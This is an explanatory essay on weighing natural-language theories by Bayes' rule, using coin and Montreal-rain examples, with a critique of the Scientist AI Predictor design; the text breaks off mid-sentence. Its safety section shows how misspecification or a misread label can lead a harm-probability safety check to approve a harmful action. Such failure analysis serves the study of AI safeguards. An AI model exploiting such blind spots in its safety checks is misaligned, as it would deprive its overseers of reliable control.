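# Theories written in natural language as Bayesian hypotheses, and the errors of the model that interprets them

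## What does it mean to weigh theories by Bayes' rule, and what is misspecification?

In Bayesian inference, someone lists several hypotheses about the world, gives each a probability, and revises those probabilities as data come in. Statisticians normally write each hypothesis as a formula. In some recent proposals for safer AI, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, the hypotheses are statements in ordinary language, and a trained model assigns their probabilities. If the model misinterprets a statement, the conclusions can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right.

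The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents Bayes' rule as a way to change degrees of belief. One starts with possibilities that exclude each other and together cover every case. When evidence arrives, one sets the degree of belief in each possibility that conflicts with it to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor, so that they sum to 1 again and keep their ratios. Readers easily overlook the requirement that the possibilities cover every case, and most of the problems come from failing to meet it.

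### Two coins

A bag holds two coins. One is fair, and the other lands heads 80% of the time. Someone draws a coin without looking at it and tosses it four times, getting heads, heads, tails, heads. Which coin is it?

Before the tosses there was no reason to favour either coin, so each gets a probability of 0.5. This starting probability is the *prior*. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. For the fair coin it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625. For the 80% coin it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1024. Bayes' rule combines the two numbers into the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after one has taken the data into account. For a hypothesis h and data D,

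P(h | D) = P(h) · P(D | h) / [sum of P(h′) · P(D | h′) over every hypothesis h′ on the list]

After four tosses, the posterior probability of the 80% coin is therefore 0.0512 / (0.0512 + 0.03125), or about 0.62, slightly up from its prior of 0.5. The fair coin has the remaining 0.38.

A Bayesian predicts the next toss by averaging over both coins, weighted by their posteriors, rather than using only the likelier one: 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.5, or about 0.69. Neither coin lands heads 69% of the time. The figure combines the randomness of the toss with uncertainty about which coin is in play. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, count this as a safety advantage. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action will do harm, ordinary training can settle on the harmless one for no good reason and leave the danger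 out of the forecast. Averaging gives weight to both explanations, so the forecast still includes the danger.

The doubt goes away with more data. If 100 tosses of the 80% coin give 80 heads, the odds in favour of the correct theory exceed 200 million to one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. If independent observations are drawn from one of a countable list of distinct theories, and that theory had a prior probability above zero, its posterior probability goes to 1 as the observations accumulate.

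### A coin that is not on the list

Now suppose the coin in hand is a third coin from the bag, which nobody knew about. It lands heads 60% of the time. The list of hypotheses still has only the fair coin and the 80% coin.

Statisticians call this *misspecification*. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) gives the standard definition: a model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters yields the distribution the data came from, and correctly specified otherwise. Writers on AI more often refer to the opposite condition, *realizability*. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains it as the assumption that the prior gives the true environment at least some probability. The two-coin problem was realizable while the coin in hand was one of the two listed, but it is misspecified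 with the 60% coin.

Bayes' rule still produces a posterior when neither hypothesis is true. Suppose 100 tosses give 60 heads. The fair coin makes that sequence about 4,700 times as probable as the 80% coin does, so the posterior of the fair coin rises to 99.98%. The forecast for the next toss is then 50% heads, although the true figure is 60%. More tosses in the same proportion do not correct the forecast. After 200, the odds for the fair coin are about 22 million to one, and the forecast is still 50%.

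The posterior doesn't reveal this, because it only compares the listed hypotheses with each other. (A separate test of fit would raise some suspicion here, since a fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses less than 3% of the time.) Because the posterior makes only this comparison, misspecification is usually a worse problem than a badly chosen prior. As Jewson notes, the prior's influence fades as the sample grows, but more data generally do not fix a misspecified model.

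Averaging the two coins' predictions could, in principle, give the correct forecast of 60% heads, with two thirds of the weight on the fair coin and one third on the 80% coin. But Bayes' rule moves the weights away from that mixture and towards a single coin. Frazier and Knoblauch (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, describe the same behaviour in general terms. In large samples, the posterior concentrates around the best-fitting model, so the averaged prediction is almost the same as that model's. They propose a posterior that, unlike the standard one, stays spread out when the model is wrong and settles on whatever mixture predicts best.

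When the listed hypotheses are about equally wrong, the posterior can still put nearly all its probability on one of them. If the true coin landed heads 66.1% of the time, neither listed coin would have a lasting advantage, but random variation in the tosses would accumulate. After 10,000 tosses, one coin or the other would have more than 99% of the posterior in roughly nineteen runs out of twenty, and which one would depend on luck. *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) analyses this behaviour for Bayesian model comparison in general. It suggests that the behaviour explains a long-standing puzzle in biology, where analyses of large genetic datasets give implausibly high probabilities to particular evolutionary trees. If one model is slightly less wrong than its rival, the posterior does eventually settle on it, but may give the worse model a very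 high probability before then.

The neuroscience study *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* gives a cleaner demonstration, because the right answer was known and deliberately removed. The study compared models of how neurons in a patch of cortex connect to each other. The researchers took a complete, noise-free wiring map generated by one of the models, removed that model from the candidates, and ran the inference again. The posterior concentrated on one or two of the remaining models, rather than spreading evenly over them as it might have if the method could detect that none was right. The ranking still carried information, since the models left with zero probability were almost all among those furthest from the original. A reader could correctly conclude that the favored models were the nearest of those tested, but not that they showed how the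 cortex is wired.

Some guarantees survive misspecification. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian forecaster never does much worse than any hypothesis on its list. If we score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the forecaster's total shortfall against a hypothesis is at most the logarithm of 1 over that hypothesis's prior. For the two coins, that is log 2, however many tosses there are. This bound only compares the forecaster with the hypotheses on the list, all of which may be far from the truth. It also covers only predictive scores. According to MIRI's essay, without realizability, probabilities may be badly calibrated, estimates of hidden quantities may be poor, and attempts to identify causes may not work.

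### Why this matters for safety

Suppose heads represents a harm, each toss represents an action an AI system might take, and a safety check blocks any action with an estimated chance of harm above 55%. The coin's actual chance of heads is 60%, so the check should block the action. But the estimate from the posterior average is 50%, so the check allows it.

A more cautious check does not necessarily fix this. Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose multiplying each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, finding the theory with the largest product, and treating its harm probability as an upper limit on the real one. They prove that for independent observations this limit holds once enough data are in. Applied to the coins after 100 tosses, the rule compares 0.9998 × 0.5 for the fair coin with about 0.0002 × 0.8 for the 80% coin. It selects the fair coin and gives a limit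 of 50%, ten points below the truth. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the true theory had a nonzero prior, as the paper states plainly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) likewise concedes that the honest posterior Scientist AI aims for can still be mistaken under misspecification.

The result therefore depends heavily on whether the list includes the true theory. When the list contains two coins, we can add more. For a system meant to reason about medicine or human behaviour, nobody can write a list of formulas and be sure it includes the right one, which makes ordinary language look attractive as a way to state theories.

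### Sentences in place of formulas

Each hypothesis about the coins was a number that fixed the probability of every possible sequence of tosses. Bayes' rule works only on hypotheses that assign probabilities to observations in this way. The 2024 paper defines a theory as a probability distribution over observations, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that we can't tell how much credit an observation gives a belief unless we know what the belief implies about the observations.

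The sentence "The coin lands heads four times in five" gives no probabilities until someone or something works out what it means. In this report, a *theory text* is a hypothesis about the world in words, before anything has turned it into probabilities. An *interpreter* is whatever assigns probabilities to data given a theory text. It might be a language model, a predictor trained for the purpose, or a program that translates the text into code.

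*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) describes a system that shows this division clearly. Its hypotheses are instructions in plain English, such as a rule for labelling numbers by whether their digits sum to an even number. A language model reads an instruction together with an input and returns a prediction, and the system scores the instruction by how well those predictions match the right answers. Any language model that can produce predictions can be used, but a different model may apply the same instruction differently, which would change the instruction's likelihood.

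Two symbols keep the parts separate. Let t be a theory text and x a possible observation. Then

- p(x | t) is the probability of x that the intended reading of t implies, where a *reading* is one precise meaning, definite enough to fix probabilities;
- q(x | t) is the probability of x that the interpreter actually assigns when given t.

For the sentence about four times in five, p(heads | t) is 0.8. If the interpreter is a good one, q(heads | t) is 0.8 as well. (Plenty of sentences are too vague to have a single obvious p, which is a difficulty of its own.) With independent observations x₁ to xₙ, the posterior of a text is

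P(t | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(t) · q(x₁ | t) · q(x₂ | t) · … · q(xₙ | t)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The intended probabilities p do not appear in this formula at all. Whatever the author of the sentence had in mind, the data can only raise or lower a text through the numbers the interpreter supplies.

This allows two faults that are easy to confuse. *Misreading* occurs when the interpreter's q(x | t) differs from p(x | t) for a particular text t. *Misspecification* occurs when the whole collection contains no text t for which q(x | t) is the true distribution of the data. Testing for misreading means comparing the interpreter's output with the meaning of the text, which requires no data from the world, while testing for misspecification means comparing that output with the world, regardless of what the text means.

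In the coin example, either fault can occur without the other. Suppose there are two theory texts, "The coin is fair" and "The coin lands heads four times in five". The interpreter always reads the first correctly, as a 50% chance of heads. It sometimes treats "four times in five" as an exaggeration and assigns heads a 60% chance instead of 80%.

| True chance of heads | Interpreter's chance of heads for "four times in five" | Misreading? | Misspecification? | Text that wins in the long run | Forecast of heads |
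|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | no | no | "four times in five" | 80%, correct |
| 60% | 80% | no | yes | "The coin is fair" | 50%, wrong |
| 80% | 60% | yes | yes | "four times in five" | 60%, wrong |
| 60% | 60% | yes | no | "four times in five" | 60%, correct |

With an 80% coin and a faulty interpreter, the list contains a true sentence, and 80 heads in 100 tosses favour it by about 25,000 to one, yet the forecast is still 20 points off. Checking only whether the list contains a true sentence and whether the posterior favours it would miss this error. The misreading itself causes the misspecification, because it removes the true distribution from the set of distributions that the interpreter actually assigns to the texts, which one can call the *effective hypothesis space*.

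With a 60% coin, the same misreading has the opposite effect. Neither sentence describes the coin when read correctly, but the interpreter misreads one of them as the correct distribution. The forecasts are therefore right, and more tosses would not expose the error. It would become apparent only when a person read the winning sentence literally and expected heads four times in five.

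## Why would theories written in language be expected to solve the missing-hypothesis problem?

The 60% coin caused trouble because nobody had listed it as a hypothesis. One possible solution is to allow every hypothesis that can be expressed, instead of listing them one by one. Bengio's group proposes this for Scientist AI. Their argument is serious, but the part about missing hypotheses relies more on computer code than on ordinary language.

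### Theories of any length

Bengio and colleagues (2025) divide the system into a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both theories and questions are statements in natural or formal language. Whole statements have an advantage over strings of words, because multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an argument, each given the earlier steps, gives the probability that the whole argument holds. Multiplying the probabilities of the words gives only the probability that someone would phrase it that way.

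They set no limit on the length of a theory, so that the family of theories is broad enough. An endless list cannot give every entry the same prior, so they use one from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on inductive inference, which favours short theories. If L(t) is the number of bits needed to write down theory t, then

P(t) ∝ 2^(−L(t))

Each extra bit in a theory's length halves its prior. Long theories are still included as hypotheses, but they have to fit the data much better than short ones to be equally probable given that data.

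Suppose that "heads 60% of the time" takes ten more bits to write than "the coin is fair". It then starts with 1/1,024 of the fair coin's prior. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the data favour the 60% theory by only about 7.5 to one, so the fair coin still leads by more than 130 to one. If heads keep coming at the same rate, the two theories draw level after about 344 tosses, and after 1,000 the 60% theory leads by about 540,000 to one. The forecast, which stayed at 50% forever when the list had two coins, moves to 60%. (A real open list would also contain 59% and 61%, which would take some of the credit, but the forecast would still end up close to 60%.)

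This only works in practice if the true theory is reasonably short. Bengio and colleagues argue that describing how the world works takes far less information than answering questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page of code, while strong play takes a large neural network. Physicists can write their basic equations in a few lines, but no computer can use them to derive the properties of a molecule exactly. The system therefore needs observations only to identify the rules, and can then use those rules to generate its own practice data.

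A theory's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a single symbol for "60%", the ten-bit penalty would disappear. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of description language an important question and leave it open, along with whether the Bayesian formalism is neutral enough between theories. For general-purpose programming languages, the lengths differ by at most the length of a translator, because adding one lets a program written in one language run in another. No such limit is guaranteed for English, because a sentence does not determine a single program.

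As of 2025, researchers had tried the proposed methods for sampling theories only in narrow domains, and only on theories short enough for a small network to generate.

### Sentences as names of variables

The July 2026 paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives the plan a mathematical form. Bengio and colleagues begin with a collection of *valid statements*, each describing a property of the world that is either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is valid, but "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" are not. Each valid statement is the name of a *statement-variable*, which equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false.

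The *Predictor* takes a statement y and some context x, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability that y is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an article from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, gives the Montreal sentence as a sample input and 0.05 as the output. An ordinary language model given the same sentence computes the probabilities of the words that could come next.

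Most existing text is unsuitable for training such a system, since a lot of it is false or makes no claim. The designers therefore add a step called *contextualization*, which rewrites every record as one of two kinds. A *factual statement* reports a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven result. A *communication act* reports that a particular source said something, with the place and date. When the Flat Earth Society's FAQ says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the training data record only that the FAQ said so in 2025, which is true. Communication acts are the default and normally include claims in scientific papers.

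In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would repeat that claim, while one trained on contextualized text would learn more about the people who make the claim.

The claim itself becomes a *latent variable*, one whose value nobody has observed and the system has to infer. A second trained component, the *Explainer*, proposes latent statements that might account for a record, and the Predictor estimates how probable they are. For any record of someone claiming x, the Explainer must include x among its proposals. For the flat-Earth record, one candidate is that the Earth is flat. Another is that a group of people share a false belief, which fits much better with everything else known about the planet. The Explainer only selects statements for the Predictor to evaluate, and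 the final probability can average over several sets of these statements.

The designers need this arrangement because factual statements are scarce. Bengio said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that most topics on which we want predictions have no established ground truth. For questions about what people want, or about history and society, we usually have only communication acts, which often contradict each other.

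### Programs with English labels

The theories that Bengio and colleagues (2026) weigh against the data are *causal models*, not simply long sentences. A causal model is a program that takes any statement-variable and returns a rule for computing its value from random noise and a finite set of causes, which are also statement-variables.

For example, the Montreal rain variable might have a single cause named "A warm front crosses Montreal on January 1st, 2030". The rule could be that rain equals 1 with probability 0.6 if the warm front equals 1, and with probability 0.02 otherwise. A computer can run this rule without any information about weather, because the rule only connects ones and zeros. The variables get their meaning from their English labels, which leave some cases open, such as whether freezing drizzle counts as rain or whether the airport counts as Montreal. Deciding these cases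 differently changes the forecast about the actual weather, even though the rule stays the same.

In the previous section's terms, a causal model is partly a formula and partly a theory text. Its mechanisms are formal, but the interpreter is needed to read the labels that give its variables meaning. The same labels appear in the users' questions and the Explainer's proposals, so misreading a label would affect those as well.

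### Is the true theory on the list?

Bengio and colleagues state realizability as an explicit condition, which they number Requirement 3.11. Let P₀ be the prior, W a causal model, and P* the true distribution over all the variables. W is correct if

P₀(· | W) = P*(·)

In words, if one assumes W, the system's probabilities match the true ones. Requirement 3.11 is that at least one correct W exists. The prior gives every causal model a probability above zero, so a correct one would have some weight from the start, which the 60% coin did not.

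They argue for the requirement in Remark 3.12 but do not prove it. Their argument is that the language for writing causal models is very general, since it includes natural language, mathematics and code of unrestricted length. They also cite the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a simple idealised computer can carry out any calculation a person could do by following a step-by-step procedure. General-purpose programming languages can express the same calculations. They conclude that every known scientific model can be written as a causal model.

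This answers the worry about coins well. It covers a coin whose rate of heads depends on the tosser, as well as models of epidemics or the climate, without anyone having to think of them in advance. A critic would need to name a scientific theory whose predictions no program could work out, and there are few candidates.

But a theory can be expressible without being correct. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is easy to program but strictly speaking false. The requirement is for a program that gives the true probabilities for all the statement-variables at once. The Church–Turing thesis supports the existence of such a program only if the true probabilities are computable, which is a further assumption, though many people would accept it. The Predictor is also part of the world it describes, so publishing a forecast can change what happens. Bengio and colleagues deal with this by adding variables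 for the forecasts that the system releases.

The larger gap is that Requirement 3.11 presupposes the meanings of statements. P* is a distribution over the truth values of statements, so the Montreal sentence must already be true or false in each possible world before one can ask whether a program predicts it correctly.

Suppose the Predictor interprets "rains" as "has any precipitation", which in Montreal in January mostly means snow. Say the right probability is 0.05 for rain and 0.4 for any precipitation. A program that gives rain a probability of 0.05 still exists, so Requirement 3.11 is satisfied, but the Predictor outputs 0.4. The Church–Turing thesis is about what programs can compute, so it doesn't guarantee that a system will attach the right meaning to an English label.

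The English labels also don't add any hypotheses to the list. The set of all programs that assign probabilities to raw data, such as thermometer readings or pixels, already includes every computable theory of those data, and it contains no English. Solomonoff's original scheme works roughly this way. If the only aim were to avoid leaving out the true hypothesis, sentences would be unnecessary, so there must be another reason to use them.

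### Why the variables have names in English

Bengio (2025) gives that reason in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. ELK, or "eliciting latent knowledge", is a problem posed by the researcher Paul Christiano and collaborators: how to find out what a model may have inferred about things nobody observed. In a conventional probabilistic model, variables get their meaning from examples in the training data, but latent variables have no examples. For instance, a model of hospital records might have an internal quantity that rises when a patient has an undetected infection, but no doctor could ask about it because nothing identifies it as infection.

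Bengio proposes using text to describe what each variable represents. The system would learn from many properties described in words and generalise to new ones, much as language models already handle new sentences. A user could then ask directly whether the patient has an infection, or whether a proposed action would hurt someone. A theory written only in code might predict the data equally well but give the user no way to ask such questions.

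I­n exchange, every answer depends on how the Predictor reads the labels, and it has to learn to read them. One might expect the designers to start with an existing language model, which has already learned a lot about what words mean. Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor is not initialised from one, although they suggest doing so in experiments that would compare the two approaches. The 2025 paper gives the motive for training from scratch, which is to avoid the tendency to imitate people that language models acquire from their training. (Its short-term plan for a safety check does use an existing model.)

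The Predictor would therefore have to learn what labels mean from contextualized data. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work for two main reasons. First, language models show that networks can learn a good deal of meaning from text, and contextualization adds information to the text without removing any, so a well-trained Predictor should become about as competent. Second, they expect a label that has to explain many different records to settle on its ordinary meaning, an effect they call semantic anchoring. But they accept that competence with language does not guarantee that a label in a factual statement refers to what people intend. They list adequate understanding of language as an assumption and want anyone who builds the system to test it.

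When an audience member asked after the FAR.AI talk which part of the programme was likely to be hardest, Bengio picked the risk that the meaning of a latent variable might drift into something else. He had arguments that it shouldn't, but he could not completely rule it out. He suggested evaluations to check that the meanings match those a normal language model would give. That seems a sensible test, but it makes a language model the standard for a system that was deliberately not built from one, and it would not detect any misreading common to both.

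*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 plan, raises a related objection. It argues that building a formal language that maps onto reality is extremely difficult and may be impossible, since researchers have been trying for decades. The 2026 design partly avoids this objection because nobody has to define "rain" or "infection" formally, but the Predictor still has to learn how such words map onto reality.

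A commenter on the post replied that an AI's causal language only needs to match the way people describe similar causes. The author answered that such a system would merely index what humans have already written. That may be a fair reply about scientific discovery, but matching human usage is the right goal for the meaning of labels. We still lack evidence that the Predictor would reach that goal.

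### Statements that must be true or false

The definition of a valid statement also removes vagueness before Bayes' rule is applied. "The river is high" has no exact threshold, but a statement-variable can only be 0 or 1, so the sentence is either left out of the collection or included as though someone had fixed a threshold.

Richard Ngo's essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian* does not discuss Scientist AI, but it objects to this kind of starting point in Bayesian thinking generally. Ngo argues that words like "large" and "happy" have no fixed boundaries, so a description that uses them can be more or less true. A commenter on the essay replies that a Bayesian can treat such categories as statistical clusters with fuzzy edges. That is possible, but it requires more than one true-or-false variable per sentence.

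Contextualization removes some of the difficulty by replacing "The river is high" with a record that the mayor said it on 3 May, which is definitely true or false. Bengio and colleagues treat moral claims the same way, in reply to the objection that their method must take sides on whether such claims can be true at all. Philosophers who disagree about that can still agree that a particular person said "torture is wrong". The paper limits its guarantees of accuracy to claims that have a determinate truth value.

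When a record says that the mayor claimed the river was high, though, the Explainer's rule requires it to propose "The river is high" as a latent variable. The Predictor must then give that statement a probability, although nobody has said what level counts as high. The hypotheses therefore remain as vague as the speakers' own words, even though contextualization has made the data definite. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to express any remaining ambiguity as uncertainty, which is part of the condition they call semantic coverage.

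Contextualization also involves interpretation. The 2026 paper converts "Red is the best color" into two valid statements, that Bengio said those words and that he prefers red. The second would be false if he was joking. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, but under the paper's strict rule it would count as a communication act because it is not a measurement, a computation or a proof.

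A language model would presumably have to make these decisions for an enormous number of records. The paper sets out what contextualization must achieve but doesn't provide an algorithm for it. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors, and recommend checking suspicious records and withholding more answers where safety is at stake.

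## What does a sentence leave open, and can that change which theory wins?

Many sentences have no single intended reading, so they don't determine the probabilities p(x | t) that we have so far treated as the interpreter's target. Fluent speakers can derive different probabilities from the same words, and the differences can be large enough to reverse a comparison between theories.

### Four gaps

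If a little drizzle falls on one suburb for ten minutes on 1 January 2030, whether the Montreal statement from Bengio and colleagues is true depends on how much drizzle counts as rain, where it has to fall, and how someone measures it.

How much water must fall to count as rain is a question of *vagueness*. A word is vague if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes cases that a better method of inquiry could settle from cases that no method could. Someone with a rain gauge can establish that 0.1 mm fell, but not whether that is enough to count as rain. In 1902 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attributed this kind of uncertainty to speakers' unsettled habits of language, and explicitly not to the interpreter's ignorance. If Peirce was right, a better interpreter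 could not settle whether 0.1 mm counts as rain, because the question has no answer.

This makes it hard to sort valid statements from invalid ones in advance. A downpour or a clear sky on 1 January would settle whether the Montreal statement is true, and only faint drizzle would leave it open, but nobody knows yet what the weather will be.

Some vague words leave open more than where the threshold lies. In *Vagueness*, an entry in an MIT Press encyclopedia of cognitive science, Égré (2026) points out that "good" and "intelligent" also leave open which qualities matter and how to weigh them. The same is presumably true of "harmful", a word that any safety check will depend on.

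An expression is *ambiguous* if it has several distinct meanings. "Montreal" can mean the city in Quebec, the island it shares with other municipalities, or a small town in Wisconsin. Égré treats vagueness as a special form of ambiguity in which the possible meanings are close together, like "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two more sharply, because a speaker can resolve an ambiguity by saying which meaning was intended, but can't make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. When someone writes statements for a machine, changing "Montreal" to "Montreal, Quebec" removes an ambiguity without changing the intended statement. Replacing "rains" with "at least 0.2 mm of rain falls" removes most of the vagueness, but it produces a new statement, which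 may not be the one a user asked about or a newspaper asserted.

*Dependence on context* means that the same words express different claims in different settings. A man of 1.8 metres may be tall in one population and not in another. "It often rains in Montreal in January" could mean often for a Canadian January, when most of what falls is snow, or often by the standards of any month. Choosing a comparison group does not remove the vagueness, because "often for a Canadian January" still has borderline cases.

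The remaining gap is that a sentence often doesn't specify *noise and background conditions*. Even if everyone agreed on what the Montreal statement means, it would not give the probability that the airport's gauge registers rain on that day, which depends on the gauge, the wind, and where the rain falls. A statement about a tendency leaves out more, including whether one wet day makes the next more likely to be wet.

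### One wet January

Suppose that someone records rain on 9 of the 31 days of a January in Montreal. (These data are invented.) Two theories compete to explain the record. One is the theory text "It often rains in Montreal in January". Its rival states that it rains on exactly 20% of January days, each day independent of the others. If the chance of rain on any day is r, the probability of exactly 9 rainy days is

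P(9 rainy days | r) = C(31, 9) · r⁹ · (1 − r)²²

where C(31, 9), about 20.2 million, is the number of ways to choose which 9 days are wet. For the rival, r is 0.2 and the likelihood is about 0.076. The theory text has no likelihood until someone decides what "often" means.

| Meaning of "often" | Likelihood | Against the 20% rival |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30% of days | 0.155 | wins by about 2 to 1 |
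| Exactly 40% of days | 0.070 | loses very narrowly |
| Exactly 50% of days | 0.0094 | loses by about 8 to 1 |
| More than 30% of days, all higher rates equally plausible | 0.022 | loses by about 3.4 to 1 |

If the two theories start with equal priors, the theory text has a posterior of 0.67 when "often" means 30% and 0.11 when it means 50%. The other theory wins once "often" means more than about 39%. We can't determine from Montreal's weather whether "often" means more or less than that.

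More data make the disagreement worse. Ten Januaries in the same proportions would favour the 30% reading over the rival by about 1,200 to 1, but would favour the rival over the 50% reading by more than a billion to one. Two people who read the word differently would both end up almost certain, one of the theory text and the other of its rival.

The last row of the table shows a less obvious problem, which is that "often" in ordinary English sets a minimum rather than an exact rate. *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004) uses the statisticians' term *simple* for a hypothesis that unambiguously gives the observations a probability. "Exactly 30% of days" is simple, but "more than 30% of days" is not, because it covers both 31% and 95%, which predict very different months. An interpreter therefore also has to say how plausible each rate is. Spreading the plausibility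 evenly up to 100% puts most of it on rates that the record makes very unlikely. Two interpreters could agree that "often" begins at 30% but spread the plausibility differently, and so disagree about which theory wins.

*Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020) reports what happened when fifteen research teams independently designed studies to answer the same five questions about moral judgments, negotiations and implicit cognition. More than 15,000 participants were randomly assigned to different teams' versions of the studies. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Because of the random assignment, differences between participants are unlikely to explain these reversals. The teams chose their own tasks and materials, so the reversals cannot all come from disagreement about what the words meant. But they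 show that a written hypothesis can look testable and still leave enough open to reverse the result.

### What vagueness does to a likelihood

If rain on 40% of days counts as "often", then surely rain on 39.9% of days does too. Repeating that step enough times leads to the absurd conclusion that rain on 1% of days is often. This is the *sorites paradox*, and philosophers have proposed several accounts of vagueness to resolve it. Each account implies something different about what to put into Bayes' rule, which needs a single number for the likelihood, although the accounts themselves are not about likelihoods.

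The Bayesian semantics that Lassiter and Goodman set out in 2017 is the easiest to use. As Égré explains it, "tall" means "having a height above t", where t is a threshold with no fixed value. Learning that someone is tall therefore makes greater heights more probable without completely ruling out any height, whereas learning that someone is taller than 173 cm rules out every height below that. In Égré's illustration, the threshold follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so "tall" applies to a height of 180 cm with probability 0.5 and to 185 cm with probability 0.84.

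Suppose that the threshold for "often" is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10% and 50% of days. If all rates of rain are equally plausible beforehand, the theory text gets a likelihood of about 0.023, which an ordinary posterior can use directly. But if we assume beforehand that the rate is below 60%, the likelihood rises to 0.053, and the rival's lead shrinks from 3.4:1 to 1.4:1. The sentence doesn't specify which rates are plausible beforehand or how the thresholds are spread.

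*Epistemicism*, which Timothy Williamson defended in 1994, holds that "often" has a sharp threshold that we can't know. At that threshold, one more rainy day in a thousand would turn "not often" into "often". On Williamson's account, the threshold depends on how many speakers use the word, and is as unpredictable as the weather months ahead. This view fits the definition of a valid statement well, because it makes every vague sentence either true or false. It also suits Bayes' rule, which can handle an unknown threshold once it has a prior. The arithmetic is the same as with a distribution over thresholds, but the probabilities now express ignorance of a fact. Weather records could never reveal the threshold, since the same weather is compatible with any threshold. Many philosophers find the hidden threshold incredible. Égré considers the view controversial, and thinks a combination of open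 meaning and imperfect knowledge best describes lexical vagueness.

Under *supervaluationism*, which Kit Fine developed in 1975, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. In the rain example, this suggests a set of likelihoods, from 0.0094 to 0.155 if the admissible meanings of "often" run from 30% to 50%. The claim that the theory text beats its rival is then neither true nor false. If the admissible meanings ran only from 25% to 35%, the theory text would beat its rival by at least 1.6 to 1 on every one of them, and we could accept the result without deciding what "often" means.

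Bayes' rule cannot take a set of meanings as input, so one would have to run it separately for each admissible meaning and report the range of posteriors, here 0.11 to 0.67. *Vagueness and imprecise credence* discusses a similar revision of Bayesianism, imprecise probabilism, which represents a rational person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. The paper also offers an alternative, which is to treat "credence" (degree of belief) as a vague word and apply supervaluationism to sentences that contain it. On either approach, a safety check would need another rule for cases where some members of the set would block an action and others would allow it. Someone would also have to decide which meanings are admissible, and "admissible" has borderline cases too.

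Degree theories, which hold that truth comes in degrees, are the hardest to use. On such a theory, "It often rains" might be true to degree 0.7 if it rains on 30% of days. The 0.7 measures how well the sentence fits that climate. It doesn't give the likelihood, which is the probability of nine rainy days if the sentence holds.

Many degree theories also break the rules of probability. In the most familiar versions, a sentence joined by "and" is only as true as its least true part. If "It often rains" and "It does not often rain" are each true to degree 0.5, then their conjunction is too, but probability theory gives every contradiction a probability of 0. Dorothy Edgington's degrees of closeness to clear truth, which she calls *verities*, avoid this problem because they obey the probability rules. Decock and Douven (2017) observe that Edgington does not explain where verities come from or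 why they should behave like probabilities, and suggest that they derive from how our concepts relate to one another in a kind of conceptual space. Being nearly true is still different from being probably true, so one would need a further principle to get a likelihood from verities. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a good one.

### Theories need help to make predictions

A theory would leave background conditions open even if every word in it were precise. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that no hypothesis in physics predicts an observation without other assumptions, including some about how the instruments work. When the prediction fails, physicists learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to all our beliefs.

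The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes two cases in which Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for a planet. The first was Uranus, whose orbit had been calculated on the assumption that there were seven planets. Astronomers kept the mechanics and added an eighth planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, inside it. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit.

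The rain example makes an assumption of this kind, that the record is complete. Suppose the observer misses one rainy day in three, perhaps by sleeping through showers at night. If "often" means 50%, the theory text now predicts recorded rain on a third of days, and its likelihood is 0.137. The rival predicts it on about 13% of days, and its likelihood is 0.012. The 50% reading, which lost by 8 to 1 before, now wins by about 12 to 1, even though the data and the meaning of "often" haven't changed.

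The comparison also depends on whether the days are independent. If the weather came in three-day blocks, each entirely wet or entirely dry, nine rainy days out of 30 would amount to only three wet blocks out of ten. The data would still favor the rival over the 50% reading, but by only 1.7 to 1.

Bayesians reply that one can treat background assumptions as uncertain as well. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, sets out the calculation. Let h be the hypothesis of interest, a an *auxiliary* (a background assumption that connects h to the data), and d the data. Then

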